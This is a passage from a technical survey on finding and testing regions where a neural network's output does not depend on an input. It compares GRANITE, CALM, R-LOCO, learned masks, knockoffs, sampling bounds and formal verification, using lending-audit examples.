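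GRANITE can also choose splits that reduce the disagreement that correlated inputs cause between independent and conditional replacement. With the same network, three levels of splits reduced the gap between permutation importance and conditional permutation importance to 2 per cent of its original size, because the inputs were nearly uncorrelated within each region. An auditor working inside such regions would not have to choose between the two kinds of replacement. But these splits may differ from the ones that remove heterogeneity, and Herbinger and colleagues note that removing both the disagreement and the heterogeneity may take many regions.

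### A different effect is not the same as no effect

A region has no heterogeneity when each input's effect is uniform across it, even if every input matters there. In the earlier example a + sa, splitting on s again reduces the heterogeneity to zero, but a matters in both halves. Independence requires the effect to be zero, so after the search an auditor still has to check how large the effects are.

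The search can also miss a region of independence. If the output is max(0, x₁), then x₁ has no effect among cases where it is negative. But x₁ doesn't interact with any other input, so its heterogeneity is zero and there is no reason to split. A plot of the output against x₁ would show the flat part.

*Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier method that analyzes dependence in the data rather than in a trained network. The analyst chooses a context variable in advance, such as a patient's sex, and grows a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, without it. At each node that splits on a given input, the method measures how much that input reveals about the outcome, first among all the cases at the node and then only among those in the context. The input's score is the average absolute difference between the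 two measurements.

One test problem is a selector with an extra gate. The outcome is 2 if X₁ = 0. Otherwise it equals X₂ in the first context and X₃ in the second. The ordinary forest importance of X₂ is 0.125 over all cases, 0.5 in the first context and 0 in the second, so comparing the contexts correctly identifies where X₂ is irrelevant.

Their second problem uses the seven segments of a digital display to predict which digit it shows. In one of two contexts, they replaced three of the segments with noise. All seven segments turned out to be context-dependent, because the four intact ones became more informative when the other three were useless. The importance of the first segment, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.62. Only the three noisy segments were irrelevant in that context, and the other four were relevant in both, so an input can be context-dependent without being irrelevant in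 any context.

Sutera and colleagues aim to detect any change in the information an input carries, even one that doesn't lead to independence. Naming the context variable in advance keeps the search small, but it only works if the analyst already suspects the right one.

### Separate regions for each input

A single tree gives every input the same regions, even inputs that don't interact with any others. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), each input instead has its own tree, which splits only on the other inputs. The resulting conditionally additive local model (CALM) adds up one contribution per input. Each contribution follows a curve, and an input has a separate curve for each of its regions.

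Fitting a CALM starts with an accurate reference model, such as boosted trees or a neural network. The procedure measures each input's heterogeneity in that model and grows a tree for every input at or above the median. It keeps the trees that most improve an additive approximation of the reference model. After getting the regions from the reference model in this way, it fits the curves to the original data. An auditor could use the network under examination as the reference model, but the resulting CALM would be a new predictor with its own errors.

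In a CALM for the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. it adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, so the prediction depends on the hour in both cases. Temperature comes closer to context-specific independence, since it barely affects the prediction at night but matters from 7 a.m. onwards.

The procedure's way of choosing trees has a weakness, which the selector illustrates. With a perfect reference model, one curve per input accounts for half of the output's variance. Adding either the tree for a, which splits on s, or the tree for b raises this to 75 per cent, but adding the tree for s, which splits on a and b, raises it to 100 per cent. The procedure would therefore keep the tree for s and discard the other two. The finished model could compute the selector exactly and would show that s has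 no effect when a and b are equal. However, it would have only one curve for a, so no plot would show that a is irrelevant when s = 0.

Growing a tree for one input at a time can also miss a joint switch. The earlier function with two switch inputs outputs a when s₁ and s₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Splitting on s₁ alone leaves the heterogeneity of a unchanged, because s₂ still determines whether a matters, so the tree for a stops before its first split. GRANITE's total, however, falls from 5/16 to 1/8 with this split, because it includes the heterogeneity of the switch inputs.

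CALMs can approximate smooth interactions, but in that case their regions don't mark where an input starts or stops mattering. In one test, the effect of x₂ changed gradually with x₃, and the CALM approximated this by dividing x₃ into four ranges. It achieved an R² of 0.958, almost as good as the 0.972 of a model that could fit a surface to pairs of inputs.

Even correct regions can be hard to read. In one study, 25 participants answered 54 per cent of questions correctly from a CALM's curves and 34 per cent from a main curve with heatmaps. Everyone saw the two conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

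### Grouping cases by the inputs they rely on

Amoukou and Brunel look for cases whose predictions rely on the same inputs. Their method, R-LOCO, applies leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) to regions. It trains one model on all the inputs and, for each input, another model without that input. For every case, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each input. It then clusters the cases by these numbers and averages the numbers within each cluster. A new case gets the averages of the cluster nearest to it in the original input space.

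Suppose the models for the selector are perfect and error is measured as squared error. Leaving out a raises the error by 1/4 in every case with s = 1 and leaves it unchanged when s = 0. Leaving out b raises it by 1/4 when s = 0 and leaves it unchanged when s = 1. Leaving out s raises it by 1/4 when a and b differ. Grouping the cases by these increases into the two tightest clusters separates s = 1 from s = 0. Clustering the raw inputs would not favor a division by s over one by a or b.

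R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so an auditor who cannot run the network on new cases can still use it. If the outputs are the network's predictions, the results describe the network, but only as well as the newly trained models can reproduce it. Results from a table of real outcomes instead describe how those outcomes depend on the inputs.

Amoukou and Brunel compared this method with Shapley values and LIME on three functions with known answers. The simplest is the six-input function from earlier, with inputs between −1 and 1 and every coefficient equal to 1, so X₁ and X₂ matter when X₆ ≤ 0 and X₃ and X₄ matter otherwise. The second has nonlinear terms, and the third has products of inputs and two switches. For each case, they counted how many of the k inputs that mattered were among each method's top k, leaving out the switch inputs. The table shows the average percentage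 over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | With products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-LOCO, true regions supplied | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| LOCO over all cases | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |

Shapley values found the right inputs for the linear function only 41 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly low. When X₆ ≤ 0, the exact Shapley value of X₁ is three quarters of X₁, and that of the irrelevant X₃ is a quarter of X₃. X₁ therefore scores higher than X₃ or X₄ ever can whenever its absolute value is above 1/3. A short calculation shows that exact Shapley values would find the right inputs about 80 per cent of the time. Shapley values do give credit to inputs that the function isn't using, as Amoukou and Brunel argue, but most of the errors in this test must come from something else, perhaps the way the values were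 estimated.

R-LOCO's accuracy depends on how well its clusters match the true regions. With products of inputs, it found 67 per cent of the relevant inputs using its own clusters and 94 per cent when given the true regions. If a cluster mixes cases from two regions, the resulting error is proportional to the share of misplaced cases.

Clustering can't separate regions that have identical importance numbers. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of an output that equals X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Leaving out either input increases the loss by X₂² in both regions, so they suggest also recording the sign of the error. An auditor who is only looking for independence doesn't need to separate these regions, because X₂ matters in both.

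### Learning a mask for each case

Hwang and colleagues, whose definition of context-set specific independence (CSSI) allows regions of any shape, proposed finding these regions with neural contextual decomposition, which trains two networks together. The first network takes a case x and gives each input a probability of being kept. Sampling from these probabilities produces a mask z of ones and zeros. The second network takes the mask and the inputs, with the masked inputs set to zero, and predicts the distribution of the outcome y.

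Training maximises the average over the data of

log E_z[p(y | x ⊙ z, z)],

where x ⊙ z is the masked input and the expectation is over masks drawn for that case. In practice, training uses the average over several sampled masks, and a smooth approximation to the draws makes it possible to compute gradients.

For the selector, an ideal mask keeps only a when s = 1 and only b when s = 0. The second network doesn't need s, because the mask already determines which bit to copy. An auditor who read only the masks would therefore miss the switch input, s. To find it, they would also have to examine how the first network computes the mask.

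This objective doesn't penalize keeping an input. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a mask that keeps every input could predict just as well. So the objective alone doesn't guarantee that the masks leave out irrelevant inputs, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

Hwang and colleagues generated data with nine independent inputs and three regions. In the even setting, each region depends on its own three inputs. In the uneven setting, one region depends on three inputs, a second on the remaining six, and the third on all nine. They also simulated moving objects that affect each other only when they are close and heading towards each other. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant input scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5.

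| Setting | Learned mask | Mixture model | Attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even, linear boundary | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Even, nonlinear boundary A | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Even, nonlinear boundary B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Uneven, linear boundary | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Uneven, nonlinear boundary A | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Uneven, nonlinear boundary B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Three moving objects | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
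| Four moving objects | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Five moving objects | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

A transformer computes how much weight to give each input, but on the nine-input data these attention weights were close to useless for finding the relevant inputs. The mixture model combines several networks and scores inputs by approximate derivatives, or Jacobians. Hwang and colleagues gave it the true number of regions in the nine-input data, which an auditor wouldn't know. It did slightly better than the learned mask in one uneven setting, but each method had only three runs, and the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

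These results concern the distribution of the data. To study an existing network, an auditor could train the two new networks on its outputs instead of real outcomes. The masks would then show which inputs are enough to imitate the network, but the auditor would still have to run the original network to check that it ignores the others. In a small example with two inputs, the method misclassified some points near the boundary between regions, so points near a boundary are good ones to check first.

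### Converting a model into an explicit structure

Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2020), in *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence*, replace a large conditional probability table with a neural network. They train it on binary data to estimate the probability that a variable is true given its parents. They then choose a threshold on the network's output, which divides the combinations of parent values into two groups. For each group, they use a single probability, the observed frequency with which the variable is true. Further thresholds create more groups.

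For the noisy selector, a well-trained network would output about 0.1 or 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 would sort the inputs into the blue and red stages of the staged tree. Shen and colleagues call such groups contexts, but a group need not fix the value of any input, and the red stage doesn't. The grouping alone therefore doesn't show that b is irrelevant when s = 1.

If every unit in a network with binary inputs outputs only 0 or 1, each unit is a logical function. A compiler can combine these functions into one circuit that gives the same answer as the network for every input. An auditor could then set input s to 1 in the circuit and check whether input b can still change the output. The result would be a proof about the network, with no sampling error.

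Most networks don't have all-or-nothing units. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues trained networks with smooth units and then replaced those with all-or-nothing ones. A proof about the altered networks wouldn't necessarily hold for the originals. Larger problems also take much longer to solve. In that experiment, a general-purpose solver took 0.25 seconds to find the most probable original message given a coded one for 10 bits, and 140 seconds for 30.

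In other tests, thresholds needed far fewer groups than a decision tree to describe an outcome that depends on how many parents are true. A decision tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to represent the exclusive-or of n parents, while one threshold is enough, even though every parent matters in every context. A description that uses few groups is therefore not evidence that any input is irrelevant anywhere.

*Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, by Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, starts from a sum-product network, which represents the joint distribution of a set of variables through layers of sums and products. A sum node mixes several distributions, roughly as if the data came from several groups of cases. A product node treats sets of variables as independent within one such group, but the group has no readable description.

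Their procedure supplies one and produces what they call a CSI-tree:

1. Convert the network to a standard form.
2. Find the training cases that belong to each product node.
3. Remove the sum nodes and arrange the product nodes as a tree, with the independent sets of variables listed at each node.
4. Train a decision tree to predict which cases go down each branch, and use its most important conditions as the branch's label.
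5. Optionally, remove branches with too few cases.

For example, a tree for three variables, Write, Study and Pass, might show that all three are independent among people who didn't write, while Study and Pass are related among those who did. The independences come from the sum-product network, but the labels are approximate, so "didn't write" may include some cases in which the variables aren't independent in the model.

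To check the results, Karanam and colleagues sampled data from three small Bayesian networks with known independences. The procedure reported 12, 12 and 25 independences, of which 10, 10 and 22 were correct for at least 80 per cent of the cases in their context. These figures do not measure how many true independences the procedure missed.

Keeping only well-supported statements made the trees much smaller. The number fell from 342 to 23 for data on plants and from 194 to 4 for data on abalone. In data on pregnancies, body mass index was independent of the other variables among women without gestational diabetes, but related to age, race and education among women with it. A clinician who co-wrote the paper confirmed that this was plausible. However, this finding is about patients, and the procedure can't be applied directly to an ordinary network that predicts an outcome from inputs.

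### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | What the regions describe | Shape of a region | Number of regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRANITE | The model | Thresholds, shared by all inputs | At most 2 to the power of the depth |
| CALM | The reference model | Thresholds, separate for each input | At most four per input by default |
| R-LOCO | The outcomes or predictions in a table | Nearest cluster | Depends on the clustering |
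| Learned mask | The data | Any shape the first network can learn | At most one per possible mask |
| Thresholds and circuit | The trained network | Any set of binary inputs | One more than the number of thresholds |
| CSI-tree | The data, through a sum-product network | Approximate thresholds | 3 to 31 statements after reduction |
| Random forest analysis | The data | One value of a named variable | One per value |

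Thresholds are easy to read but fit some boundaries badly. The earlier function, which follows x₁ when x₁x₂ < 1/2 and x₂ otherwise, has a curved boundary. A tree can only approximate the curve with steps, and more accuracy requires more regions. A learned mask can follow the curve but produces no rule that an auditor could quote. Amoukou and Brunel get such rules by training a decision tree to predict their cluster assignments. On the linear test function, the tree split first on the sign of X₆, which is the true switch.

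The most detailed evidence on stability comes from refitting CALMs on five overlapping samples of each of 24 datasets, with 376 inputs in total. For 77 per cent of the inputs, all five fits agreed on whether to split the input, and for 71 per cent they agreed on all the variables in its tree. Where the same rule recurred, its threshold usually moved by less than a tenth of the input's standard deviation. But an input that was never split counts as agreement, so the agreement rates may be lower for the inputs an auditor cares about most.

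The choice of clustering method made a large difference to R-LOCO's results on some problems. Depending on the method, R-LOCO found 73 to 96 per cent of the relevant inputs on the nonlinear function, and 50 to 68 per cent with products of inputs. An auditor can't measure this share on a real network, because nobody knows which inputs are truly relevant. Amoukou and Brunel suggest checking how much the importance numbers vary within each cluster, since they should vary little in a good one.

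GRANITE's time and memory grow with the square of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases with ten inputs require ten million model outputs. Fitting a CALM took a median of 21 seconds on a laptop and at most two minutes, but the time to find its trees grows with the square of the number of inputs. R-LOCO trains a new model for each input, which would take a lot of computation for images with thousands of pixels. All of these procedures except compiling a circuit can return an independence that doesn't hold exactly, so an auditor should test each region they find on fresh cases.

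## How to test whether an input matters within a region

Suppose a search suggests that postcode doesn't affect a lending model's output for applicants with a credit history. Because the model is deterministic, a single pair of these applications that differ only in postcode but get different outputs would refute the exact claim. Pairs with matching outputs can't prove it unless the auditor checks every possible pair.

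If many randomly drawn pairs agree, exceptions are still unlikely to be common. Suppose the auditor draws n pairs independently from a stated distribution, and let q be the probability that a pair disagrees. The chance that all n agree is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is below 5 per cent if q is more than about 3/n. If all n agree, the auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that q is below about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 pairs and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. If the test allows outputs to differ by up to a tolerance t, the same bound applies to the share of pairs whose outputs differ by more than t. One such pair among the n raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

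### A query test step by step

The following test checks the approximate claim that changing input i within a region moves the output by more than t in at most a fraction α of cases.

1. Define the region, preferably without using input i, and estimate what share of real cases it contains.
2. Choose how to replace input i. Independent replacement suits a claim about the network itself. Redraw any value that takes the copy outside the region.
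3. Fix t and α before running anything.
4. Draw n cases from the region, make one altered copy of each, and run the network on both.
5. Record the change in output for every pair.
6. Report n, the number of changes above t, the upper bound on their share, and the pair with the largest change.

If α is 1 per cent, 299 pairs without an exception are enough, which takes 598 runs of the network.

Each pair needs a new case, because trying 299 postcodes on one applicant would reveal a lot about that applicant and almost nothing about the region. The result also depends on the replacement distribution. If the model penalises a single district with 0.05 per cent of the population, and the auditor draws postcodes in proportion to population, only about one pair in 1,000 will involve that district. A sample of 299 pairs would include no postcode from it about three times in four.

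An auditor who only wants to refute the exact claim can follow the network's gradient towards cases where the output is more sensitive to input i, instead of sampling at random. A counterexample found this way refutes the claim, but the search can't be used to estimate how common exceptions are.

### A guarantee for every point

The 3/n bound allows rare exceptions of any size. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing, then studied how many queries it takes to rule out large exceptions too. Their test draws n points uniformly from a neighbourhood of the case and reports dependence if the output differs from its baseline at any of them. It never reports dependence when the model is flat in that neighbourhood, because the output then equals its baseline at every point.

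It can miss a departure, and the chance of this depends on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input. If one input varies over a range of width δ and the output departs by ε somewhere in that range, it must also depart by smaller amounts nearby, over a stretch of width 2ε/L. A random point lands in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n points detect the departure with probability

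1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

When p inputs vary together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the power p. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This gives 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so a 90 per cent chance of detection takes about 22,000 queries (they say roughly 20,000).

This formula is too optimistic if the departure peaks at the edge of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside it. For one input, a 95 per cent chance of detection then takes 14 queries instead of six. For ten inputs with a peak in the corner, the fraction shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the test needs about 22 million queries instead of 22,000. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no test that only queries the model can do much better in the worst case.

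The 3/n bound doesn't grow with the number of inputs because it applies to the share of exceptions rather than to the worst one. An auditor can therefore support a claim about most cases in a region by sampling, but with more than a few inputs, a claim about every case needs a proof.

### When the auditor doesn't know the region

Random queries over the whole input space are a poor way to find a small region. If an input matters in only 0.1 per cent of cases, the probability that 1,000 random queries all miss the region where it matters is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. It takes 2,995 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting that region.

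A query that lands in the region may still not reveal that the input matters, because the new value also has to change the output. The selector function, for example, outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0. Suppose s = 1 in one case in 1,000. Redrawing a by a fair coin flip leaves it unchanged half the time, so an auditor needs 5,990 random queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the output change. An auditor who suspected that s mattered could set it to 1 and would need only five queries for the same chance.

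Even a vague suspicion about where an input matters helps the auditor test for it. Suppose the selector has 17 further binary inputs that don't affect its output. The auditor could set each of the 19 inputs other than a to each of its values in turn, and redraw a five times in each of these 38 contexts. This takes 190 queries and detects the dependence with a probability of at least 97 per cent. If the dependence appeared only when two other inputs had particular values, the same approach applied to pairs of inputs would take 3,420 queries.

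### Many contexts at once

With 20 binary inputs, each input has 723 contexts that fix at most two of the others: one that fixes none, 38 that fix one and 684 that fix two. That makes 14,460 hypotheses of the form "input i doesn't matter in context c". If all of them were true and the auditor tested each at the 5 per cent level, about 723 tests would give a false positive.

This problem doesn't arise for the exact claim about a deterministic network, because a disagreeing pair is a counterexample however many contexts the auditor searched to find it. The auditor can still make the opposite error. The 3/n bound can fail up to 5 per cent of the time, so among thousands of contexts that pass the test, some may have more exceptions than their bounds allow. For all 14,460 bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each has to rise from 3/n to about 12.6/n.

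| Largest acceptable share of exceptions | Agreeing pairs needed, one context | Agreeing pairs needed in each of 14,460 contexts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 120 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,252 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12,569 |

The total is smaller than it looks, because each pair that tests an input counts towards 191 of that input's 723 contexts.

Noisy measurements can cause false alarms. Real outcomes vary even between identical applicants, so a test of the real-world claim can find a difference by chance. A test of the approximate claim can also give a false alarm if the sample happens to contain a higher proportion of exceptions than the region as a whole.

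The most striking of 723 contexts will almost always look significant in the data that suggested it, even if the input never matters. One remedy is sample splitting, which means looking for regions in one part of the data and testing them on the rest, where the chance of a false alarm is the usual 5 per cent. In *The Holdout Randomization Test*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) use such a split to test inputs over a whole dataset. They fit a predictive model on one part and compute its error on the other. They then redraw one input many times, given the values of the others, and check how often the error is as low as before. This gives a p-value for each input, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the input added nothing. An auditor who can run the network at will may not need to split the data, since new queries are easy to run.

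The other remedy accepts some false discoveries but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected proportion among all discoveries. To keep this rate below 5 per cent, Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the first k as discoveries. With 14,460 tests and 300 discoveries, the cut-off is about 0.001, and about 15 of the discoveries may be false. Guarding against even one false discovery would require a cut-off of 0.0000035.

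*Refining Genetic Discoveries of Group Knockoffs via A Feature-level Filter* (2024) notes that this guarantee assumes the p-values are independent or positively dependent. An auditor can't be sure that they are, because contexts overlap heavily (the cases with s = 1 include those with s = 1 and a = 0). A stricter version works under any dependence, but it divides every cut-off by about ten for this many tests.

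The overlap can also save work. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) first tests whether an input matters at all and, only if that test is positive, tests which time window matters. The same order suits nested contexts, because an input that never matters in a region can't matter in any part of it. But a dependence in a small part of the region may be too diluted for the first test to detect, in which case the procedure never tests that part separately.

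*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) applies false discovery control to a fixed model. For a single prediction, the method replaces groups of inputs with draws from an uninformative distribution and tests which groups matter. The tests are about the network rather than the data, but each covers only one prediction.

All of these corrections limit false claims that an input matters. An auditor who wants to say that postcode doesn't matter in a region has to guard against missing a real effect, and a test that finds no effect may have had too few cases to detect one. The upper bound from the query test is better evidence that postcode doesn't matter.

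### Local knockoffs

Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, control false discoveries separately in each region of the input space. They call input j a local null at a point x if the outcome Y is independent of X_j when the other inputs are fixed at their values in x. An input is an r-local null at x if it is a local null at every point where each input is within r of its value in x.

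This definition lets X_j vary over its whole range, even beyond the neighbourhood. In the earlier function, which depends on x₁ when x₁x₂ < 1/2 and on x₂ otherwise, x₂ has no effect near the point (0.8, 0.2). But it isn't a local null there, because raising it above 0.625 changes the output. It is a local null at (0.3, 0.2), where x₁x₂ stays below 1/2 for every value of x₂. Local nulls therefore correspond to contexts, not to the more flexible regions of context-set specific independence (CSSI).

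The method relies on knockoffs, which are fake inputs that serve as controls. Without looking at the outcome, the analyst generates one for each real input so that swapping any inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (Barber and Candès, 2018) explains that this helps because a procedure that tends to select an irrelevant input by mistake is equally likely to select its knockoff.

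The analyst gives every input and every knockoff an importance score, by any method that treats them alike, and subtracts each knockoff's score from that of its original. For an irrelevant input, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure selects the inputs whose difference is at least τ, where τ is the smallest positive number for which

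(1 + number of differences at or below −τ) / (number of differences at or above τ)

is no more than the target rate. With a target of 20 per cent, for example, 20 differences above τ and three below −τ are acceptable, since 4/20 = 0.2.

To make this local, Gimenez and Zou generate the knockoffs once from the full dataset. They choose points at least 2r apart and, for each point, keep only the cases whose real inputs and knockoffs both lie within r of it. They compute the scores and the threshold separately for each subset. They prove that at each point the expected share of r-local nulls among the selected inputs stays below the target.

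Restricting the data to a region before generating the knockoffs would be simpler, but it would leave fewer cases for modelling the inputs. It would also require knockoffs for the distribution of inputs within the region, which is generally intractable.

The method was tested on simulated genetic data with 200 inputs, each 0, 1 or 2. One switch input determined which half of the remaining relevant inputs could affect the outcome, and a second switch halved that set again. Given the correct division into one, two or four regions, the method kept the local false discovery rate at its 20 per cent target throughout, though it found fewer of the relevant inputs when the sample was small. With four regions, a large proportion of the inputs chosen by an ordinary global selection were irrelevant in any given region.

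Gimenez and Zou also suggest finding the regions by trying many splits and keeping the one that changes the importance scores most. They state that the guarantee holds however the analyst chooses the points, but their proof treats the points as fixed. An analyst who uses the outcomes to choose the points would therefore be safer testing on separate data.

The 1 in the formula creates a further problem for small models. With a target of 20 per cent, the procedure selects either at least five inputs or none. In a region where only one or two inputs matter, it will usually select none.

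Local knockoffs test a null hypothesis about the real outcome Y, not the network's output. A result for postcode would therefore show whether postcode helps to predict default, regardless of how the lending model uses it. An auditor could replace Y with the network's output, but someone who can run the network has little reason to, because the query test is more direct. Knockoffs are more useful for checking whether the network's regions match those in the world. A lender could build the knockoffs from applicants whose outcomes it doesn't know. Barber and Candès prove that the knockoffs remain valid if the proportion of defaults among those applicants differs from the proportion in the labelled sample.

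### Interval analysis

Interval analysis replaces some of the numbers in a calculation with ranges, and computes a range that must contain the result. For example, the two-unit network for the selector computes max(0, a + s − 1) + max(0, b − s), where each input can take any value from 0 to 1. If s = 1, a = 0.7 and b ranges from 0 to 1, then b − s lies between −1 and 0. This one calculation shows that the second unit outputs 0, and the network outputs exactly 0.7, for every value of b.

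To cover every case with s = 1, a has to vary as well. The output then ranges from 0 to 1, which doesn't show whether a or b is responsible. If the range of a is cut into 100 pieces, the output varies by at most 0.01 within each piece. This proves that changing b alone can't move the output by more than 0.01 when s = 1. However, each additional input that has to be cut multiplies the number of pieces.

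*A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas, 2023) avoids this by varying one input at a time and fixing the others at their values in a given case. The algorithm keeps halving the input's range until it can classify each piece as keeping the output within a chosen interval or taking it outside. The input's relevance is the share of its range that takes the output outside the interval.

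The experiments used small networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements, with 0.8 to 1 as the output interval for the correct class. For one flower, petal length had a relevance of 0.70 and sepal width had none. In a network with eight hidden units, sepal length and sepal width had zero relevance for every setosa flower. Each flower required a separate proof, so this result doesn't cover the values between them and doesn't establish irrelevance across a region. Even for a single flower, changing an input with zero relevance could still move the output within the interval.

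Varying one input at a time is feasible even for a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, which Adam and Likas trained to read handwritten digits. They say that varying all the inputs together already takes an intolerable amount of computation with about ten inputs.

### Formal verification

Programs called verifiers use tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible outcomes of checking whether a network's class stays the same: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. The check can be limited to changes in some of the inputs. The strongest verifiers repeatedly split the problem into easier parts and can in principle settle any such question given enough time.

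To verify independence, the auditor gives the program two copies of the network whose inputs agree except for input i. The program searches the region for a case where the two outputs differ by more than t. If it proves that no such case exists, the claim holds for every case in the region, with no sampling error.

Until recently, the standard format for such questions couldn't express a comparison between two runs of the same network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a new version can. One of the new benchmarks concerns monotonicity in networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. A network is monotonic if raising an input never lowers the output, so checking this also involves comparing two runs. The standard collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

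Other networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organisers chose these networks as tests, and the tools may not be able to verify all of them. The properties to be verified for the largest networks are also easier to prove than those an audit would need. One benchmark, of small image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters, only requires checking whether the class stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255. A region such as "all applicants with a credit history" is far larger. Proving a property over a region of that size is not feasible for language models with billions of parameters.

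A proof may also not match the software exactly, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic while a running network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues use a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only to within 0.0001, since rounding can decide whether they count. An audit can avoid most such disputes by setting t slightly above zero.

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to proving independence region by region. Its tool, Libra, checks whether changing a sensitive input, such as age, can change the predicted class. Libra cuts the input space into boxes using only the other inputs, so two people who differ only in age fall in the same box. It then works backwards from the output in each box to find where age makes a difference.

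In the introductory example for Libra, a network with four hidden units approves or refuses credit based on age and the amount requested, both scaled from 0 to 1. Libra proves that age never changes the decision for amounts up to 0.5. It finds that age matters for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which make up 21 per cent of the input space, and leaves amounts above 0.75 undecided because analysing them would exceed the computing limit.

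They also trained networks on German credit data with 17 inputs. In some of the training data, they gave bad credit ratings to people aged 60 and over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. Using Libra, they found that for requests above that amount, age could change the decision in a median of 23 per cent of the input space, compared with 7 per cent for networks trained on data without this bias. For smaller requests, both figures were below 0.5 per cent, although such requests make up only 4 per cent of the space. By default, Libra treats all combinations of inputs as equally likely, so these percentages don't show how many real applicants age would affect.

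Coverage fell quickly as networks grew. On census data with 23 inputs and a 13-hour time limit, Libra analysed the whole input space for a network with ten hidden units, 89 per cent of it for one with 20, and 37 per cent for one with 40. It covered a larger share of smaller regions. With 320 hidden units, it covered 99.9 per cent of a region containing 0.009 per cent of the input space, but 88 per cent of a region containing 8 per cent.

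Partial results like these are still useful. *Fairify* (2022), which describes a similar tool, explains that one counterexample refutes the claim for the whole input space, a proof for one region establishes the claim there, and establishing it everywhere requires a proof for every region.

### What a region-level audit should report

No well-known audit from 2025 or 2026 reports a network's dependence on its inputs region by region, although a less prominent one may exist. Libra's output is the closest template. It lists where the class is independent of an input, where it isn't, and how much of the input space remains undecided. An audit based on queries would also need to describe how the auditor sampled, because its results depend on the sampling.

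Some entries apply to the whole audit: the exact version of the network and its software, the source of the cases, the method used to find the regions, and whether the auditor tested those regions on fresh cases. The audit should also give the number of region-input combinations tested, including those that produced no finding, and the share of real cases that no tested region covers. The remaining entries apply to one input in one region. The table shows these entries for postcode in an invented lending model, from an audit that tested 40 combinations.

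| Entry | Applicants with a credit history | Applicants without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants | 90% | 10% |
| Replacement for postcode | Drawn from all applicants | Drawn from all applicants |
| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest acceptable share of exceptions | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pairs tested | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes above the tolerance | 0 | 412 |
| Share of exceptions, allowing for 40 tests | Below 0.06% | 36% to 46% |
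| Largest change in the score | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| Exact independence | Refuted | Refuted |
| Approximate independence | Supported | Refuted |

The change of 0.004 rules out exact independence for applicants with a credit history, so the audit can report only approximate independence for them. The audit should include the pair of applications that produced this change, so that anyone with access to the model can rerun them.

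## Experiments in which the switching input is known

On real data, nobody knows for certain which inputs matter in which region, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Researchers therefore generate data from a rule that contains a switch input and check whether an explanation method finds that input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes checking an explanation against the process that generated the data from checking it against the behaviour of the trained model. The results can differ because the network may not have learned the rule.

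### Eleven inputs and one switch

The most common datasets of this kind have eleven inputs, x₁ to x₁₁, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U comes from one of three formulas:

- A: U = x₁x₂
- B: U = x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4
- C: U = −10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + e^(−x₁₀) − 2.4

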